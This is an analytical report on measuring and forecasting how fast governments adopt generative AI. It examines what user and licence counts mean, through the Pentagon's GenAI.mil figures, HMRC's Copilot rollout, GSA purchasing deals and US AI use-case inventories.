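# Forecasting how fast large governments adopt generative AI, and what adoption counts measure

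## What it means for a government to adopt generative AI

Generative AI is software that produces text, images or computer code in response to written requests. Office staff mostly use it through a chat window or a button in their email or word processor, to draft letters, shorten long documents, turn meeting notes into minutes and correct their writing. For *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?*, Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues (2026) surveyed 3,362 public sector workers in the UK, the US, South Africa and seven EU countries in March 2025. Of those who had used generative AI at work, more than 70% wrote emails with it and more than half used it to read, review or edit documents. Far fewer used it for face-to-face work with the public. The respondents came from an online panel and do not represent any country's workforce, so the survey is a better guide to what people use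 the tools for than to how many people use them.

Governments get generative AI tools in several ways. A department can buy licences for some or all of its staff. Britain's tax authority, HMRC, bought a first 32,000 for Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works inside Microsoft's office programs, according to Computer Weekly's *HMRC rolls out Microsoft Copilot AI*. A government can build its own platform, as Japan's Digital Agency, which runs much of the state's shared IT, did with GENAI. The agency's *Launch of Large-Scale Pilot Project for “Government AI GENAI”* puts the first opening at about 100,000 staff from 29 May 2026, with a goal of 180,000. A chatbot can also come with office software that a department already pays for. Microsoft Copilot Chat is one example, and the UK Department for Education (2026) encourages its staff to use it. A department can use more than one route.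 The UK Department for Business and Trade (2026) offers both Microsoft Copilot and its own DBT Assist, so a person who uses both may appear in two sets of figures.

The remaining route is a private account. Unsanctioned use, in which staff use AI tools at work that their employer did not supply, seems to be common. Hill (2026), in *Why we need a Scaling State*, reports a survey of 1,265 civil servants by the British think tank Re:State. About 30% used AI in their work, and 59% of those, or roughly 18% of all respondents, used tools from outside their department at least some of the time. None of this use appears in a department's own records.

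### From access to dependence

People use the word "adoption" for conditions that can lie years apart. An invented department of 10,000 staff makes the differences easier to see.

Access means having a licence or an account, whether or not the person uses it. In January the department buys 8,000 licences, one for each employee who works mainly at a desk. Its access figure rises from zero to 8,000 on the day the contract starts, before anyone has used the tool.

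Over the next twelve months, 6,000 people try the tool. These are its ever-users, the people who have used it at least once since launch. Official reports often call them "unique users", as in the War Department's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*, about the US military's chatbot platform. The total can only rise, because someone who used the tool once in February is still counted in December.

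Regular use has to be measured over a set period. Active users are the people who used a tool at least once in that period, such as a day, a week or 30 days. In an ordinary December week, the department has 2,400 active users. The adoption rate is the number of active users divided by a stated base, and the choice of base changes the result considerably. The department's rate is 30% of licence holders but 24% of all staff. A press office could report 75% by dividing ever-users by licence holders.

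Intensity of use is how much active users use the tool, measured in prompts (the requests they type), working hours or share of tasks. A count of active users leaves this out. Suppose the 2,400 spend 4,800 hours with the tool in that December week. About 600 heavy users account for 3,600 of those hours, or six hours each, and the other 1,800 average 40 minutes. On a 40-hour week the whole department works 400,000 hours, so staff use the tool for 1.2% of their working time. The department can measure intensity from usage logs, the activity records the software keeps, or by asking staff. Logs capture prompts more easily than hours.

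An organisation is institutionally dependent on a tool when it could no longer do its work to standard without it. Among the 600 heavy users are 200 people who answer letters from the public. Their unit used to have 300 staff, who each answered 100 letters a month, for a total of 30,000. The tool now drafts the replies, so each person manages 150, and the department has cut 100 posts. If the supplier ended the service tomorrow, the unit could answer only 20,000 letters a month, and 10,000 would go unanswered. The department therefore depends on the tool in that unit, which has 2% of its staff. The other 2,200 weekly users would go back to writing their own emails. The dependence comes from what the department gave up when it adopted the tool, such as posts, skills and the old procedure. A department with 9,000 weekly users that had given up nothing could lose the tool and would only work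 more slowly for a month.

The assimilation gap is the lag between acquiring a technology and using it regularly. Suppose a department acquires 8,000 licences one January but doesn't reach 4,000 weekly users until January two years later. Its assimilation gap, measured at half the licences, is two years.

Real departments seldom publish enough to fill in all these steps. The closest case is small. The Digital Agency's *デジタル庁職員による生成AIの利用実績* (2025), a set of slides on generative AI use by its own staff, presents three months of logs from before GENAI went to the other ministries.

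| | Invented department | Agency staff in Japan, May to July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 10,000 | about 1,200 |
| Access | 8,000 | all staff |
| Ever-users | 6,000 after a year (60% of staff) | about 950 after three months (79%) |
| Active users in a week | 2,400 (24%) | 292 to 385 (24% to 32%) |
| Intensity of use | 4,800 hours a week, 1.2% of working time | about 65,000 uses, or 14 per active user per week |
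| Institutional dependence | 10,000 letters a month unanswered without the tool | no figure |

Four in five of the agency's staff had tried GENAI, and about three in ten used it in a typical week. Of those who tried it, 178 used it fewer than five times in three months and 184 used it a hundred times or more. Half of the division heads never used it. Almost the same number of people used GENAI in the weeks of 26 May and 21 July (350 and 351), but the number of uses fell from 6,907 to 3,916, a drop of more than 40% per person that a count of users would miss. The agency warns that staff transfers, busy periods such as parliamentary sessions, changes to the screens and growing skill may have affected the weekly numbers, and a practised user may need fewer attempts.

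### The diffusion curve

Researchers who study how technologies spread usually plot the share of possible users who have adopted a technology over time. For most technologies, this diffusion curve is S-shaped. It starts nearly flat because early versions are awkward and few people have a colleague who can show them how to use them. It steepens once each new user becomes an example to others and employers begin to buy the technology and train staff in earnest. It flattens when most people who have a use for the technology already have it.

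The ceiling is the level at which the forecaster assumes the curve will flatten. In the invented department, the ceiling for weekly use might be all 10,000 staff, the 8,000 licence holders, or 5,000 people if much desk work turns out not to suit the tool. With 2,400 weekly users, the department would be about a quarter, a third or half of the way to the ceiling. Early data do little to settle which ceiling is right, because the first year would look much the same in each case.

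Forecasters with little data on a new technology often assume that its adoption will follow the same curve as that of older ones. The past cases they consider similar enough to predict from are called the reference class. For office technology in government, the obvious cases are email, mobile devices and cloud computing (renting computing power and storage from a supplier's data centres). Researchers disagree about whether these cases fit generative AI. Hill expects government to follow the private sector slowly, as it did with the PC and the cloud. Esnaashari and colleagues argue that departments brought in most earlier systems through large top-down programmes, whereas a worker can start using a chatbot alone. In their EU sample, 65% had used generative AI at work, but only 19% reported that their organisation had adopted AI. Among UK respondents, use of generative AI had risen from 22%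 in 2023 to 55%.

Both views can be right, since they concern different steps. First use can spread as fast as a phone app, while reorganising work moves at the pace of public procurement. Hill retells the economic historian Paul David's account of the electric motor, which American factories could buy in the 1880s but got little out of until the 1920s. The gains came when managers took out the central drive shaft, gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the floor. By that account, the number of motors bought would have been a poor guide to when factories changed. Access, first use, regular use and dependence each need a separate curve, and these can have quite different shapes. Access jumps on contract dates, while the number of people who have ever used the tools keeps climbing even when weekly use is level, as it roughly was at the Digital Agency.

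Forecasters want such curves for governments because officials have to commit money and staff years before they know how much use will grow. Japan's ministries must pay for GENAI themselves from fiscal 2027, according to the Digital Agency's slides on government use of the platform, *政府内における生成AI「源内」の活用について* (2026). In the US, the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, signed deals for ChatGPT Enterprise and Claude at $1 a year per agency and Gemini at 47 cents, Hill notes. It would be risky to assume those prices will last, and later bills will depend on how much staff use the tools by then. Heavy use also needs more computing power. In *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*, Harper (2026) quotes the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, as scared by AI going into everything, "mainly because of capacity".

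Security planners need to know how many staff will look for a tool elsewhere if the department does not supply one. The Joint Research Centre (2026), the European Commission's research service, interviewed 31 people across eight administrations and describes civil servants trying commercial tools outside official channels. In France, the government inspectorate IGAS (2026) concludes that ending this requires secure general-purpose tools for every public official. Providing them would be a large increase on the €26.2 million that French ministries committed to AI between 2023 and 2025. Departments also need to plan for training new users (HMRC staff must complete a 90-minute session before they get a Copilot licence) and for keeping enough people who can still do the work by hand.

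A department that cannot leave its supplier has weak bargaining power when the contract comes up for renewal. Hill describes British procurement teams in which nobody wants to be the person who chose such a supplier. The Digital Agency builds GENAI from loosely connected parts, with several companies' models, partly to avoid depending on one supplier. Its slides also quote a government plan to keep the option of switching models if an AI company suffers an outage or withdraws, which would help keep public services running.

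### What governments publish

A government's bargaining power and continuity of service depend on how much it relies on the tools, and its budget depends largely on how intensively it uses them. Most published figures cover access and first use, which is the central difficulty in forecasting from them. These are the usual measures partly because contracts already state the number of licences and the software already keeps a list of accounts, whereas measuring reliance requires working out what would happen without the tool. Few governments measure what the tools achieve. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, found that only 10 of 36 members report any measurement, financial or otherwise, of the impact of AI uses in government.

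No fixed ratio links one step to the next. Another department could report the same 6,000 ever-users as the invented one and have no unit like the letters team, or it could be running its benefit payments through the tool. An outsider with only the total could not tell which. The Digital Agency nonetheless concluded from its three-month trial that generative AI is indispensable to government bodies. It had usage logs and a questionnaire answered by 110 staff, which included a question on how necessary they felt generative AI would be to their work. Neither tested how the agency would manage without it.

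Governments differ greatly in what they publish about their use of AI. The United States publishes an inventory of AI use cases, which counts applications, not people. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) gives 1,757 for 2024 and 3,611 for 2025 across 56 agencies, with 1,818 of the 2025 cases deployed or in pilots. The inventory exempts the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, as Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026) note in *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, so for the military the public relies on officials' remarks, such as one official's statement in September 2026 that 1.7 million people had used GenAI.mil. Britain publishes trial results and staff surveys. Ministers told the UK Parliament that a Copilot trial had an 83% adoption rate in its first month, and Government Transformation's *Quarter of civil servants say AI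 saves them at least an hour* reports that 27% believe AI saves them that much time each week. Japan reports by ministry. The Digital Agency's *令和７年度第３回 各府省庁生成AIシステム定期報告概要* (2026), a summary of ministries' regular returns, shows that all 25 ministries and agencies had begun using generative AI by the end of 2025, 18 of them throughout the organisation, but the agency keeps the government-wide GENAI logs private. Australia's count of about 29,000 paid Copilot licences in 67 public bodies became public because a senator asked each of them, as iTnews' *Fed gov pays to access at least six AI suites* explains. For China, Atkinson and O'Bryan offer an outside estimate. They ran a commercial detector of AI-written text over six Chinese and four American series of official documents and found averages near zero in 2021 and, by early 2026, 7% of the text in the Chinese series and 5% in the American.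 The two countries' margins of error overlap almost entirely, and the detector's accuracy in Chinese has had few independent checks.

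## Checking a headline user count: the Pentagon's GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil is a website through which US service members, civilian defence staff and contractors use commercial chatbots for unclassified work. The Pentagon opened it on 9 December 2025 with Google's Gemini and added OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok on 31 August 2026, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*. Officials gave a user count about a dozen times in the first ten months. Few governments publish a figure that often, and the repetition lets outsiders check the counts against one another.

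The launch explains a good deal about the early numbers, because the platform's ever-users include everyone who logged in only because the Secretary of War told them to. The secretary, Pete Hegseth, told every member of the department to log in and wrote that AI "should be in your battle rhythm every single day", in a message quoted on the website of Joint Base San Antonio, a military base in Texas. A pop-up announced the tool on launch day (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*). A little over a week later, the trade news site DefenseScoop found mixed reactions and many questions among staff (*The era of GenAI.mil is here*).

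### The dated figures

The numbers reached the public by several routes, some more trustworthy than others. The department wrote three of the statements itself: its February press release about OpenAI, Stanley's testimony to Congress (*Written Statement for the Record*, 2026), and a June notice from the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which Stanley heads and which runs the platform. Reporters quoted two officials at length: James Mazol (deputy undersecretary for research and engineering) in Harper's article, and Emil Michael (the Pentagon's chief technology officer) in DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says*.

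The remaining figures are scattered across several sources. An unnamed official gave the first total to a reporter for DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil*, and Jacob Glassman, a deputy assistant secretary, gave another at a conference that DefenseScoop (2026) covered. Two appear in headlines, Kelley's (2026) *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* and Graham's (2026) *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*. SOAA's *Despite Early Missteps, GenAI.mil Could Be a Force Multiplier* and CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) report two more second-hand, from the department's own posts and announcements.

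| Date | Figure and wording | Who gave it | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025, stated in September 2026 | "roughly 80,000 people" using generative AI | Mazol | Harper |
| December 2025, stated in June 2026 | 80,000 AI users | Michael | DefenseScoop |
| 2 February 2026 | "1.1 million unique users" | unnamed Pentagon official | DefenseScoop |
| 9 February | more than "one million unique users" | press release | War Department |
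| 23 April | more than 1.2 million "discrete users" | Glassman | DefenseScoop |
| 1 May | 1.3 million personnel | department announcement | SOAA |
| 14 May | "over 1.2 million users" | Stanley | Stanley |
| 22 May | 1.3 million users, more than 57 million prompts | official LinkedIn post | CDO Magazine |
| 12 June | 1.5 million of 3.5 million people "using AI every day" | Michael | DefenseScoop |
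| 24 June | over 1.6 million personnel "have used GenAI.mil" | office notice | CDAO |
| 2 July | "almost 1.7M users" | Stanley | Kelley |
| 22 September | 1.7 million of 3 million "have used GenAI.mil"; about half a million use generative AI "pretty much every day" | Mazol | Harper |
| 24 September | "more than 2 million users in one week" | the Pentagon's top AI officer | Graham |

The user counts from February to July form a single rising series, because "unique users", "discrete users" and people who "have used" the platform all mean people who have used it at least once. The one drop is small. The department announced 1.3 million on 1 May, and two weeks later Stanley told Congress "over 1.2 million". A cumulative total cannot fall, so his staff had probably drafted the testimony from an older count. (The reported number of agents, the small custom assistants that staff build on the platform,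 also fell, from 100,000 in April to 60,000 in the same testimony.) An error this small in the user count hardly matters to a forecaster, but the errors in the baseline, the June claim about daily use and the weekly figure from late September do.

### Where the 80,000 comes from

Officials measure GenAI.mil's growth from 80,000 users, but they disagree about the date of that figure and which tools those people were using. Mazol dates it to the start of the second Trump administration, in January 2025, and connects it with chatbots that the Air Force Research Laboratory and other military bodies had built for their own use. Michael dates it to December 2025, just before GenAI.mil opened. *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) gives 80,000 as the number of people on GenAI.mil at its launch.

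The most likely origin is older than any of these. In June 2024 the laboratory launched a chatbot called NIPRGPT, named after the military's unclassified network. That September, Military Times (2024) reported that more than 80,000 members of the Air Force and Space Force had experimented with it. If officials are remembering this number, their figure counts people in two services who had tried one tool at least once in its first three months.

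NIPRGPT kept growing after that, and an Air Force spokesperson put its final total at 700,000 users across the Pentagon, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Shutting Down AI Chatbot NIPRGPT*. The Air Force closed it on 31 December 2025, three weeks after GenAI.mil opened, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force sunsetting NIPRGPT generative AI platform by Dec. 31*. So 700,000 people had used just one of the department's chatbots when, by Michael's count, the department supposedly had only 80,000 AI users. The Army also had its own tool, CamoGPT, and some staff used a third called AskSage.

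This greatly lowers the growth figure. Going from 80,000 to 1.5 million is a nineteenfold rise in six months. Going from 700,000 people who had ever used the old tool to 1.5 million who had used the new one is a little more than a doubling, and even that slightly overstates the growth, because the 700,000 leaves out people who had used only CamoGPT or AskSage. Mazol may have meant 80,000 *regular* users in January 2025, in which case the fair comparison is with his own figure of half a million near-daily users in September 2026, about a sixfold rise over twenty months.

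NIPRGPT also helps explain how quickly GenAI.mil grew in its first two months. Many NIPRGPT users needed a replacement by New Year, and GenAI.mil was the obvious choice. But even if all 700,000 had moved over by 2 February, at least 400,000 of GenAI.mil's 1.1 million users had never used NIPRGPT.

### How ever-users became daily users

On 12 June, at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, Michael said that 1.5 million people out of 3.5 million were using AI every day. That figure falls between the counts of people who had ever used the platform, which were 1.3 million on 22 May and 1.6 million on 24 June. If he meant daily users, 94% of everyone who had logged in by 24 June was using the tool every day. By comparison, the Japanese Digital Agency's logs show that between 31% and 41% of those who had tried that government's chatbot used it in any given week.

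Mazol's remarks in September make Michael's figure of 1.5 million daily users even harder to take literally. Mazol, who works in the same part of the department as Michael, put near-daily users at about half a million. If both figures were right, about a million people stopped using the tool daily over the summer. No official has mentioned such a drop, and it would be odd while the department was still promoting the tool. Michael was most likely citing the number of people who had ever used it and saying "every day" loosely.

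DefenseScoop's reporter handled the remark carefully, opening the story by saying that 1.5 million personnel now used the platform and keeping "every day" inside the quotation. Three days later Constantin wrote that GenAI.mil had 1.5 million daily users, up from 80,000 at its launch. Both claims are wrong, and together they imply a gain of 1.4 million daily users in six months. A forecaster who fitted a curve to them would start at three times the level that Mazol gave in September.

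Slips like this are easy to make because the department itself blurs the terms. CDAO's *Organization* reports on its history page that the platform reached "1 million unique active users". The phrase combines "unique", the word for a lifetime total, with "active", the word for a count within a set period, without specifying the period.

### Two million users in one week

Mazol said that a total of 1.7 million people had used GenAI.mil. Two days later, Graham's headline gave more than 2 million users in a single week. The total includes everyone who used the tool in any given week, so at most one of these figures can be right as stated.

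Mazol's number was probably out of date. Kelley had reported almost 1.7 million on 2 July. Four days later, Edwards (2026) cited that article and rounded the number up to 1.7 million, and the department was still giving 1.7 million on 1 September, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. The total had grown from 1.3 million on 1 May to almost 1.7 million two months later, or by roughly 6,000 people a day. It would be strange if growth had then stopped for twelve weeks, even as ChatGPT arrived. At the May and June pace, about 2.2 million people would have used the platform at some point by 22 September.

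That suggests one way to reconcile the two officials' statements. The total may have passed 2 million during that week and been misreported at some stage as 2 million users *within* the week, which would repeat the June mistake. Alternatively, if the office adds up the users of each model, it counts anyone who tried both Gemini and ChatGPT after 31 August twice. It may also count everyone who opens the site for any purpose. On 26 June, CDAO moved GAMECHANGER, a search tool for the department's policy documents, on to GenAI.mil, and people who go there to look up a regulation may use the site without using a chatbot.

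The headline may also be correct, in which case two thirds of the workforce would be using the platform weekly and the figure would be the most important in the series. But that would require about 300,000 people to have joined since Mazol's 1.7 million, and every earlier user to have returned in the same seven days, including those who had stopped using the platform months before. That is too much to accept without a definition of "user" and the dates of the week. Until the office supplies them, the figure is best left out of the active-user series and recorded as unresolved.

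### What 57 million prompts amount to

The number of prompts is a check on the user count that doesn't depend on anyone's wording. In May the official count was 57 million prompts from 1.3 million users, or about 44 each. The tool had been out for a little over 23 weeks by 22 May, so the average user typed roughly two prompts a week.

This understates use by people who joined late, since it spreads their prompts over weeks when they had no account. The dated totals allow a rough correction, assuming people joined at an even pace between each pair of dates. About 1.1 million joined during the first eight weeks, another 100,000 by late April and 100,000 more by 22 May. On that assumption, they had been users for about 17 weeks on average, and the rate rises to two and a half prompts a week. The correction is small because most users joined early. Staff at Japan's Digital Agency who had used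 generative AI at least once averaged about five uses a week over three months, though that agency exists to promote digital tools and may define a "use" differently.

Average use doesn't show how much individuals varied, but it does limit how many people could have used the platform nearly every day. The 1.3 million users together produced about 2.4 million prompts in an average week. Half a million people entering one prompt each working day would produce 2.5 million. So the platform cannot have had anything like half a million near-daily users for most of the period up to May, and 1.5 million daily users would have needed three times the recorded volume even at one prompt a day each. If Mazol's estimate for September is right, the volume must have grown severalfold during the summer, since people who use a chatbot for their job nearly every day rarely make only one request a day. That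 could well have happened, and a current prompt total would show whether it did. But in its notice of 24 June the department gave only "tens of millions", which is vaguer than the figure it had released a month before.

The history page on the office's website gives a second official prompt count, nearly 40 million alongside 1 million users, but dates it only to 2026. The platform reached a million users by the start of February. If the prompt count also dates from then, staff typed 5 million prompts a week in the first eight weeks and only about 1.1 million a week from February to late May, a fall of nearly four fifths. If the prompt count instead dates from mid-April and the page kept the round million for users, the weekly volume was about 2.2 million until then and 3.2 million afterwards, a rise of almost half. The two prompt totals are therefore consistent with most people abandoning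 the tool after the launch or with steadily growing use, depending on when the 40 million were counted.

Prompt counts also don't measure the value of the work. Michael described staff loading a year's papers into the tool and drafting a report to Congress in five hours instead of 200. If that is typical of even a few offices, a handful of prompts can matter more than thousands of corrected emails. He gave this as an illustration and didn't say how many reports staff had written that way.

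### Half a million out of how many

Mazol's half a million near-daily users are 29% of the people who have ever used GenAI.mil. They are 17% of the workforce using his figure of 3 million, and 14% using the 3.5 million that Michael gave in June. The 1.7 million people who have ever used GenAI.mil are 57% of the smaller workforce figure and 49% of the larger, so whether they are a majority depends on which figure is used.

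It matters more whether the base of 3 million includes everyone counted as a user. DefenseScoop described the 3 million as service members, civilian employees and contractors, while OpenAI and Fortune mentioned only military and civilian staff. The users include contractors, so if the 3 million leaves them out, every rate calculated on it is too high. The Coast Guard adds a smaller mismatch, because its members reportedly have access to GenAI.mil although the service belongs to the Department of Homeland Security. People who have retired or resigned since December are also no longer in the base, but presumably remain in the total of people who have ever used GenAI.mil.

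The count also misses some official use. The Army kept CamoGPT and its own chatbot workspace when the other services moved towards GenAI.mil, according to DefenseScoop (2026), and the Pentagon's series leaves out soldiers who use only those. Many of the 3 million, such as tank crews on exercise, do little desk work, so the share of users among people with a realistic use for the tool must be higher than 17%. No one has published how much higher, because no official has published a total for desk workers alone.

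The number of active users in an ordinary week is missing, though it would be the most useful figure for a forecaster. It must be between the half a million near-daily users and the 1.7 million or more people who have ever used GenAI.mil, or 17% to 57% of the 3 million. The Japanese ratio of weekly users to people who had ever used the tool would give 520,000 to 690,000, towards the bottom of that range. If that is right, most or nearly all of the people who use GenAI.mil in a given week use it nearly every day. Such frequent use would be unusual, which is a reason to suspect that either the Pentagon keeps more of its users than the Japanese agency did or Mazol's half a million includes some who log in only two or three times a week.

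### The case for rapid adoption

Even after these corrections, half a million near-daily users within ten months of launch is a large number. It is about fifteen times the 32,000 Copilot licences that the British tax authority first bought, and a licence may go unused. Mazol's wording was loose ("I would say", people who "seem to be" using it), and he cited no log. But even if the true number were half his figure, 250,000 people, or 8% of the workforce, would be using generative AI on most days. A year earlier, each service had its own rules and some staff had no approved tool.

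First use of GenAI.mil also spread quickly, even allowing for the order to log in. NIPRGPT took three months to reach 80,000 people and a year and a half to reach 700,000, while GenAI.mil passed 1 million in two months. Part of the difference is that the Army had blocked NIPRGPT, whereas five of the six military branches adopted GenAI.mil and the Navy made it mandatory for its users. Michael's explanation was that people already used chatbots in their private lives and knew what they could do, so the department only had to provide one. Esnaashari and colleagues similarly found that European public sector workers took up the tools well before their employers did.

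Demand for training is mixed evidence of real interest in the tool. By June, 50,000 people had signed up for courses and there was a waiting list, which an order from above does not usually produce. But those who signed up were only about 3% of the 1.5 million users at the time. Nearly everyone else had either taught themselves or used the tool too little to need training.

A forecaster can therefore keep two figures from the series. Several official statements support the first, that about 1.7 million people had used GenAI.mil at least once by early July 2026. The second is one senior official's rough estimate that about half a million people used generative AI nearly every day in September. The first is a good measure of how fast the department can get a tool to its staff. Only the second is much evidence of regular use, and a single estimate cannot show whether regular use is spreading.

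### Questions for any user count

The same five questions will sort out most official figures, whichever government publishes them.

1. *Who is a user?* It may be a person, an account, a device or a visit. Find out whether someone who uses two models counts twice, and whether contractors, leavers and staff from other departments are in the total.

2. *Doing what?* Typing a prompt is use, and opening a page may not be. Having permission is only access. On 9 February 2026, in OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026), the company described the platform as "used by 3 million civilian and military personnel", a week after the Pentagon had counted 1.1 million. Three million was the number of people allowed to use it.

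3. *In which window?* If the statement names no day, week or month, treat the number as ever-users, since that is the largest total available and the one officials most often quote. If it does name one, look at the figures published just before and after. A "daily" count that fits neatly into a series of lifetime totals is almost certainly a lifetime total.

4. *Out of how many?* Write down the base and check that it covers the same people as the count. Then work out the rate again on at least one other plausible base. If the conclusion changes, it rested on the choice of base.

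5. *Counted by whom, and when?* Go back to the earliest statement and note whether the number came from a log, a survey or a speech. Three articles that repeat 1.7 million over one summer are one observation, and the date that belongs beside it on a curve is 2 July, when it first appeared.

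## Counts of licences, accounts and use cases, and how targets distort them

The Pentagon's totals count people who opened the tool. Most other published figures count an earlier step, such as a contract, a licence, an entry in a register or an announcement. Many of these figures are accurate, and a forecaster can use them as limits on use, since nobody can use an official tool before having access to it. But plotting a count of permissions as a count of users is misleading.

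### Licences and eligibility

The largest number in circulation is 23 million. On 10 September, OpenAI wrote in *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) that more than one million government employees already had access to ChatGPT. A new agreement with the General Services Administration (GSA) would extend "eligibility" to a public-sector workforce of about 23 million, because it opened the federal terms to state, local and tribal governments. Will (2026), in *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*, reported the same day that the deal "expands access" to those 23 million people. The number would be the same whether every town in the country signed up or none did, so it should not be plotted on an adoption curve.

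OpenAI's figure of one million is a loose count of access, and the company did not break it down by level of government. It probably excludes GenAI.mil, the military platform that ChatGPT had joined ten days earlier, because that platform was open to about 3 million people.

OpenAI and GSA made their first deal in August 2025 under OneGov, GSA's programme for negotiating a single price for the whole government. OpenAI's *Providing ChatGPT to the entire U.S. federal workforce* promised "universal access" for every *participating* agency, at $1 for the year. The Independent's *OpenAI wants ChatGPT to run the US government* (2025) reported this as over 2 million federal workers who "will now have access". Thirteen months later, despite the low price, OpenAI's own total was a little over half that, even counting all its existing government agreements.

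GSA (2026) gives a larger figure, saying the AI deals have "expanded access to AI tools for roughly 3.5 million federal employees". It covers several suppliers, and is so far above The Independent's 2 million that it probably includes the armed forces. It also looks like the number of employees who could benefit rather than the number of accounts.

Price affects licence counts as much as wording does. In the Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*, a GSA spokesperson said that before the deal an agency paid $191 a year for each ChatGPT Enterprise user. Afterwards it paid $1 whether it had 1,000 users or 5,000. Under the old price, managers had a reason to leave out anyone unlikely to use the tool, because the agency paid for unused licences, so the number of licences was a rough forecast of use. At $1 that reason disappears. Other suppliers'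 prices were as low, with GSA (2025) announcing xAI's Grok at 42 cents per agency. Licence counts from before and after August 2025 should therefore be treated as separate series, because a jump between them reflects the discount.

GSA's estimate that the AI deals saved about $1.4 billion has the same weakness. At $191 each, that would be 7.3 million annual subscriptions, or about two for each of the federal government's 3.5 million employees. This is only a rough check of scale, because agencies can hold several suppliers' products and list prices differ. But the total probably includes a great many licences that agencies would never have bought at full price.

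Eric Ueland, deputy director for management at the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), said that more than three quarters of the 24 large departments and agencies covered by the CFO Act had each deployed a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees in 2025, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* (2026). That implies access for at least 180,000 people. This figure is more useful because it describes something agencies had done. It is also a demanding claim, because Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts only 13 agencies with more than 15,000 staff in the 2025 returns, which exclude the Pentagon. So at least five of Ueland's agencies must have between 10,000 and 15,000 employees and have given a chatbot to most of them, or else some agencies counted contractors.

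### HMRC's planned licences and its actual ones

HMRC, Britain's tax authority, offers a rare chance to compare a plan with the result. In October 2025 it announced 32,000 Microsoft 365 Copilot licences for that year and 50,000 in 2026 (Horton, 2025, *HMRC Launches Largest Government Copilot Rollout*). Six months later its chief AI officer, James Mitton, told a conference that it had rolled out 29,000 (Horton, 2026, *HMRC rolls out 29,000 Copilot licences*). In May 2026 Microsoft put the first stage at 28,000, "with a view to extending this to 50,000" (Wall, 2026, *How HMRC is building a world-class AI-driven tax system for the UK*).

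HMRC has about 66,000 staff, so 29,000 licences cover 44% of them and 50,000 would cover 76%. The 29,000 is about a tenth short of the first target of 32,000. The second target, 50,000 by the end of 2026, is still achievable because HMRC rolled out nearly 5,000 licences a month between October and April and now needs fewer than 3,000 a month. A chart showing 32,000 licences in October 2025 would have counted licences bought rather than rolled out. The announced figure is best treated as the department's own forecast, to be checked on a set date.

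Staff must take a 90-minute course first, which probably explains part of the gap. The Accountant's *HMRC expands AI skills drive* reports that 25,549 people were trained on Copilot, citing figures released under freedom of information. If that count is as recent as Mitton's, up to 3,500 of the 29,000 licences he counted belonged to staff who had not yet taken the course.

According to the same release, only 13.2% of HMRC staff, about 8,700 people, had taken the AI module of One Big Thing, a training programme for the whole civil service. HMRC had timed its Copilot rollout to coincide with the programme's 2025 launch. Three times as many had taken the course that came with a Copilot licence. People will take training to get a tool, which shows interest in the tool, but it also means that the number trained tracks the number of licences on offer, so a department that published both figures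 would be giving nearly the same information twice. The more than 2,000 people who finished the course within a day are better evidence of eagerness, because they did not wait for a reminder.

HMRC's chief digital and information officer, Daljit Rehal, made a broader claim in a Bloomberg Tax interview excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *AI Use Helps UK Tax Authority Recover About £8 Billion Annually* (2025). He said that a majority of employees say they use AI "in some form". A majority of 66,000 is more than 33,000 people, which exceeds the number of Copilot licences, so the claim must include other tools, possibly Copilot Chat, which comes with Microsoft's office package. Mitton credits the £8 billion in the headline to what he calls the "less exciting side of AI", such as the machine learning that has helped HMRC find unpaid tax for years. Generative AI did not produce that money, though someone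 who read only the headline could easily assume that it did.

### Use cases

OMB collects the yearly US inventory of AI use cases and sets its rules. Its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) defines a use case as "the specific scenario in which AI is designed, developed, procured, or used" to carry out an agency's mission, improve its decisions or benefit the public. A chatbot that 50,000 people use every day can be one use case, and so can an image classifier that two scientists are still building, because the inventory includes projects in development, pilots, working systems and systems retired in the past year.

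The totals over time appear to rise steeply only if one ignores the differences between their sources. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, counted about 1,200 current and planned use cases for fiscal 2022, defining a use case as a challenge or opportunity that AI may solve. FedScoop gives the consolidated White House totals for the next two years, and PYMNTS's *Washington Is Putting AI to Work Across Federal Agencies* gives a later total for 2024.

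| Year | Use cases | Agencies reporting | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2022 | about 1,200 | 20 | GAO |
| 2023 | 710 | 21 | FedScoop, Brookings |
| 2024, first total | 1,757 | 37 | FedScoop |
| 2024, later total | 2,133 | 41 | PYMNTS |
| 2025 | 3,611 | 41 | Brookings |

The counts in the first two rows used different definitions and covered different agencies, so the 40% drop between them is not evidence that federal AI use fell. The two rows for 2024 explain why press reports of growth in 2025 differed. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reported 105%, measured from a base of 1,757, while others reported about 70%, measured from 2,133. Both calculations are correct, but the larger base is better because it includes four more agencies, which had probably reported late. Government Executive also gives 56 submitting agencies for 2025, where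 Brookings gives 41.

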